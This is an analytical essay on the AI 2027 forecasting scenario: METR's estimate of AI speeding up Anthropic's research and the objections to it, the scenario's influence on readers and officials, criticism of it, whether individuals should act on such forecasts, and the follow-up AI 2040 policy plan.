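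The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

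Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what this meant for AI 2027. They inferred that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7 to the original pace of 1.

They put this five months ahead of the scenario. In AI 2027, the AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as in the old timelines model, overall progress is then only about 1.45 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic had already passed that point in October.

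The five-month figure applies only to the research speed-up and doesn't replace the overall 70% to 90%. METR's assessment also doesn't make the chapter on China any more accurate. Oddly, the research speed-up had been among the measures furthest behind in August. It matters more than the others for what comes next because it drives the second half of the story.

In the update, all the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance before 2029.

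They reached these forecasts in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's researchers say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gave late 2027. None of these extrapolations allows for AI speeding up progress further.

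Lifland and colleagues also returned to the AI Futures Model, which had not predicted this. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which it did, and the median for SAR in those was February 2027. This is a standard way to update, but here it leaves only a small share of the simulations, and those may have got the speed-up right for the wrong reasons. They looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

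If METR is right, this is a considerable success for the scenario. AI 2027 describes AI substantially speeding up its own development before it can replace the researchers, and that seems to be happening roughly on the story's schedule. It would also be a failure for the newer model, since the team moved its dates later in December 2025 largely because it had become less optimistic about this kind of early speed-up. The original model predicted more of it, but that counts little in the model's favor because a bug exaggerated the effect.

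Like the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How solid is the speed-up?

Outsiders can't check the most important number, AI's 80% share of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

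The speed-up due to AI is 1 plus AI's share of the acceleration times the extra pace, so it varies a lot with both numbers:

| Overall pace compared with the past | If AI causes 80% of the acceleration | If AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.6 | 2 |

In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July.

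The most detailed objections come from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observed that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli used a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

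(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In a follow-up of November 28, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration.

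This is a good objection to the 1.7 figure, but a weaker one to AI 2027. A share of 50% would still give 1.45, about what the scenario implies for the end of 2026. And if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. Whether the effect is direct or indirect matters for the future, because a company that relies on extra computing power has to keep paying for chips and finding somewhere to put them.

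Cotra and Tadepalli also disagree about how much AI can be helping individual researchers. Cotra reasoned that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Experiments limit research about as much as labour does, so labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the required speedup is perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff had reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which Cotra noted was a close match.

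Tadepalli found such numbers unbelievable. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers seven times as fast would make up for losing 91% of the computing power for experiments, since 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. Anthropic's researchers might not accept that trade. OpenAI had asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. By the same formula, that is a speed-up of only about 1.3. The survey was at a different company, but asking researchers how much computing power they would give up probably produces more sober answers than asking them for a multiple.

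METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, has since added some direct evidence from a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the experiment covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

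Tadepalli thought that Google DeepMind's published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. DeepMind's newest models had also caught up with its rivals' models, which is hard to explain if AI-assisted research now determines which company leads.

Tadepalli conceded that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind. The gap between the companies' public models has closed, but outsiders can't measure the gap between their internal models, which may remain.

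Even if the speed-up is real, it doesn't show how quickly TED-AI would follow SAR. Tadepalli pointed out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, and that an AI superhuman at that work might still need data from medicine, law or business that takes a long time to collect. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson wrote that he now expected AI to automate AI research much sooner, but he only moderately raised the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. Progress has doubled without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but the shortage could still come later. So the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI rests on much less evidence than the forecast for SAR.

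Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the authors had moved in the right direction, but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

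## Who AI 2027 reached, and whether it helped them decide

Many people saw AI 2027, and at least one very senior official has mentioned it. There is much less evidence that it changed minds, and very little that it changed decisions. Much of that evidence comes from the AI Futures Project itself.

### Readers

Lifland told Filan that the response to AI 2027 was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The authors went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which is popular in the AI industry. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), has the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

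Lifland thinks the scenario's name helped fix readers' attention on the year more than the team had anticipated. Some people focused on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He still believes many readers moved in the right direction, towards thinking that very capable AI could come soon, but this is only his impression, and it is the result he was hoping for.

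The AI Futures Project wanted critics of AI 2027 to write down what they expected instead, so it offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. Many people disagreed with AI 2027, but few wrote a scenario of their own. titotal responded with a story called "Slopworld", which the team praised, although titotal said it wasn't a forecast. Lifland told Filan that the alternatives were less exciting than he had hoped and that little good work had built on AI 2027.

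A few readers have publicly described their reactions. The writer Leighton Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, said the forecast sounded "borderline insane" but wasn't, and began to wonder whether the novelist Paul Kingsnorth was right to be so hostile to AI. Woodhouse had already started paying more attention to AI after a trip to Wyoming, so AI 2027 may have strengthened an existing worry.

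### Washington

The most senior known reader of AI 2027 is Vice President JD Vance. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), published six days after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but Douthat had just mentioned his last guest's prophecies of AI-driven doom, and that guest was Kokotajlo.

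Vance's main worries differed from the scenario's. He expected AI to change work fairly slowly and compared it to the cash machine, which he said hadn't reduced the number of bank tellers. He was more concerned about teenagers getting attached to chatbots, and also mentioned the collapse of cybersecurity and trouble with communications in space. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He thought the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and hoped the Pope would.

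One of the scenario's defenders on LessWrong thought that getting a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable was an immensely good outcome for a single piece of writing. But Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause. Vance did sound more worried than he had in February, when he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. One interview can't show whether AI 2027 contributed to that change.

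Other officials remained dismissive. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, which made dominance by one model look far-fetched. This is a fair point against one part of AI 2027, since OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals is larger than any real company's, but it isn't an argument against the forecast that AI will speed up AI research.

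The administration later began to take AI risk more seriously, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to a new frontier model. That is a more likely cause than AI 2027, which had been available to officials since April 2025.

The AI Futures Project also reaches officials through its tabletop exercises. It says it has run more than 30, and lists congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants. With 8 to 14 players each, 30 exercises would have room for 240 to 420 people, a very small but well-placed audience. The players start with a superhuman coder in American hands and a stolen copy of its weights in China. Most games end in superintelligence. In some games, governments fail to respond and the leading company ends up in charge. In others, someone invades Taiwan, and a few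 have ended in a third world war.

The project reports that many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. This is the project's own account, and an exercise can help participants think without changing policy. But congressional staffers rarely say publicly where they got an idea, so the exercises could have had more effect than the public record shows.

The AI Futures Project's fundraising material describes what the nonprofit hopes to achieve. *AI Futures Project*, its pitch on the crowdfunding site Manifund, argues that many influential people barely pay attention to AGI, and that even those trying to make it go well make foreseeable mistakes, such as underestimating the effect of AI that companies use internally. On its donation page, also titled *AI Futures Project*, the nonprofit says it is developing policy recommendations and wargames for decision-makers.

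The clearest decision anyone has linked to AI 2027 is a small grant. One of the posts collected under *AI Futures Project* announces that Scott Alexander's blog is giving $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Center for Future Generations writes similar scenarios and explains them to EU policymakers. The announcement describes AI 2027's reception in the United States as encouraging. But Alexander rewrote much of AI 2027, so this decision came from one of its own contributors.

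### Fiction, marketing and the race with China

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the AI 2027 website thanks for reviewing the text, has been one of the scenario's harshest critics. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his earlier verdict that it was "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and he thought the future was very unlikely to unfold as described. He also called such material practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, since it persuades investors that AGI is near, and complained that the country had built its whole AI policy around a fantasy.

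The authors would agree that events won't match the story in detail. But people tend to find a vivid story more convincing than a bare claim, even though each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he counted this as one of its strengths. Marcus objects to the same effect. Whether it does harm depends on whether readers were worrying too little or too much before reading the scenario.

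His other charges are weaker. Investors were already putting large sums into OpenAI when AI 2027 came out, so they didn't need the scenario to get excited. If the White House had built its policy around AI 2027, it's unlikely that Vance would have predicted slow change in the job market or that Sacks would have mocked the doomers.

Marcus was writing after Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later, a change the press also covered. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had changed his forecast of when AI would be able to code autonomously, which is not a date for human extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. Lifland also told Filan that the front page of the newer model initially showed his own numbers, clearly labelled,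 but that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo.

"Postponed" was too strong. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even after the forecasts moved later. The forecast dates then moved earlier again during 2026. Marcus had written that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", with far more certainty than the authors ever claimed for their own dates.

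Other critics worry that the story encourages a race. One wrote on LessWrong that readers generally took it as a warning about competition with China, because the thriller plot overshadows the part about safety. In the story, only American AI turns out aligned, so being safe and beating China look like the same goal. The critic cited Vance's answer to Douthat as proof that AI 2027 had failed.

A defender replied that the plot teaches the opposite lesson, since humanity survives only in the ending where the Americans slow down even though China doesn't. Another pointed out that the US government had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Kokotajlo answers that AI 2027 depicts an incompetent government controlled by corporate lobbyists, and that he never meant it as an example of good policy.

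Still, Vance may have understood the scenario well. A reader who comes away doubting that the United States could risk pausing for long has noticed the same difficulty as the authors, who gave up on writing an ending with a long pause.

### Should anyone act on a forecast like this?

titotal's critique of the timelines model ended with a complaint about how people use such models. They had seen people take "shoddy toy models" seriously and base life decisions on AI 2027. In physics, they wrote, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone takes it seriously. They advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could blow up in their faces if they turned out to be badly wrong.

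In their December 2025 reply, Lifland and colleagues argued that nobody can avoid assuming a timeline. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. Someone deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, or that it could be near if they refuse any costly commitment. They wrote that the real alternative to a model is "vibes", and that vibes plus a flawed model are better than vibes alone. They compared AI 2027 to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects them to predict the war.

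They liked the idea of robust plans, but said that such plans have to work even if AGI comes soon. Lifland added that extreme uncertainty can mean almost anything. If AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during three years of law school is 0.3%. Giving even a little weight to what AI company executives expect makes that chance much higher.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose law school takes three years and costs $300,000, including lost earnings. It then adds $40,000 a year to the graduate's pay for 30 years, but the extra pay stops when AGI arrives. Ignoring interest, the student loses $300,000 if AGI arrives during law school, loses $100,000 if it arrives five years after graduation, and gains $900,000 if it doesn't arrive during the student's career. The average result depends on how likely each case is:

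| AGI during law school | Five years after graduation | Not during the career | Average gain (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 85% | $740,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | $480,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | $240,000 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | $0 |
| 55% | 30% | 15% | −$60,000 |

In his example, Lifland assumes a 10% chance of AGI during law school and concludes that going is still worthwhile, and the table supports that conclusion. But he also assumes that a student would be glad to have gone if AGI came any time after graduation. With these numbers, a graduate needs seven and a half years of work to earn back the cost, so the chance of AGI in the years just after law school matters too.

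The table also shows how a flawed model can do damage. Corrections to Method 1 of the timelines model cut Lifland's estimated probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A superhuman coder is not AGI and wouldn't put lawyers out of work, but a careless student might have used those figures as the chance of AGI during law school. The student would then have concluded from the original figure that they should stay away, and from the corrected one that they should enrol. titotal was worried about this kind of mistake, and "a flawed model is better than none" is poor advice for someone who can't tell how flawed the model is.

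titotal's own rule doesn't settle the question either. If avoiding disaster means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, the student should never go, however unlikely AGI is, because staying out of law school costs nothing. If it means avoiding the biggest regret, the student should always go. Going risks losing $300,000, but staying away risks missing out on $900,000. To choose between these rules, the student has to consider how likely each case is, which brings back the timeline.

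Waiting may be a better plan. If the student learned during a year's delay which of the three cases was true, deferring would be worth $344,000 on average in the table's third row, compared with $240,000 for starting at once. In practice, the student would learn much less in a year, but might still learn something useful. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years during 2026.

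A writer who works on AI governance defended this sort of hedging, despite having called titotal's technical critique phenomenal. They argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people are underreacting to AI. In a quick search, they had found people who moved into AI safety, saved more, saved less and donated the difference, or put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. The writer thought none of these would do irreversible damage if AGI took longer. That is too optimistic about children, since people who wait a few years may be unable to have them later. Some people saved more and others less, so a forecast of early AGI evidently isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

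The same writer thought that plans robust to every timeline may not exist in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state-level policy or work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to spend years building expertise. A compromise serves neither case well. When the best plans differ this much and few people are working on either, even rough evidence about timelines is valuable. Good models also take time to build, and there may not be enough time if timelines are short. The writer conceded that policy people might lose credibility by overreacting, and that this could be worse than reacting too late.

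This is a good argument for having forecasts, but it also makes their errors more harmful, because someone who chooses between two careers on rough evidence may choose the wrong one if that evidence is mistaken. A commenter who had spent over a decade writing forecasts of new technologies put AI 2027 in the top 1% of such reports, but warned that people who just believe the reports' conclusions tend to fare badly. The commenter thought the reports' value was in showing which assumptions matter. The law student can use the table this way, to see how likely early AGI would have to be before law school stopped making sense.

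### A plan instead of a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The project calls it a recommendation to US policymakers and "*not* a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the method to Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, in an interview for the podcast *Scaling Laws*. He calls it "scenario scrutiny". The planner assumes that the government adopts the plan, then works out year by year what would happen, because many plans fall apart when somebody looks at them this closely. In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options:

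| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while keeping its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to proceed slowly, with each side checking the other |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut it all down |

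The authors recommend Plan A, which directly answers Vance's worry that China wouldn't pause. Under the plan, all new AI chips go to data centres with American and Chinese inspectors, and the participants publish all the research and training done there. Neither country can then race in secret, and outside scientists can look for safety problems. Companies in other countries can also catch up, so that no single government or company controls the most powerful AI. Ordinary use of AI stays private and runs in separate data centres, whose connections are too slow for efficient training.

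Under the plan, the world keeps building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapses, the race that follows will be faster than the one it prevented. Frazier raised this danger using Tom Davidson's phrase "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it roughly ten times as fast. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the countries destroy the data centres they built under the deal if it breaks down. This might work as a deterrent, but if it fails, rival powers would have to wreck each other's infrastructure in the middle of a crisis.

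Kokotajlo told Frazier that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier to get. One early reader of the launch post objected that AI 2027 assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's outlook by 2028, and that it neglects the simpler possibility that the government takes over the AI companies.

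The authors didn't expect quick success. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". In August he told Frazier he was encouraged that, after *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He didn't claim that the scenario had caused the petition, and the timing alone is no reason to think it did. The scenario had more influence on Frazier, who said he would assign *AI 2040* to his law students and have them test their own policy ideas in the same way.
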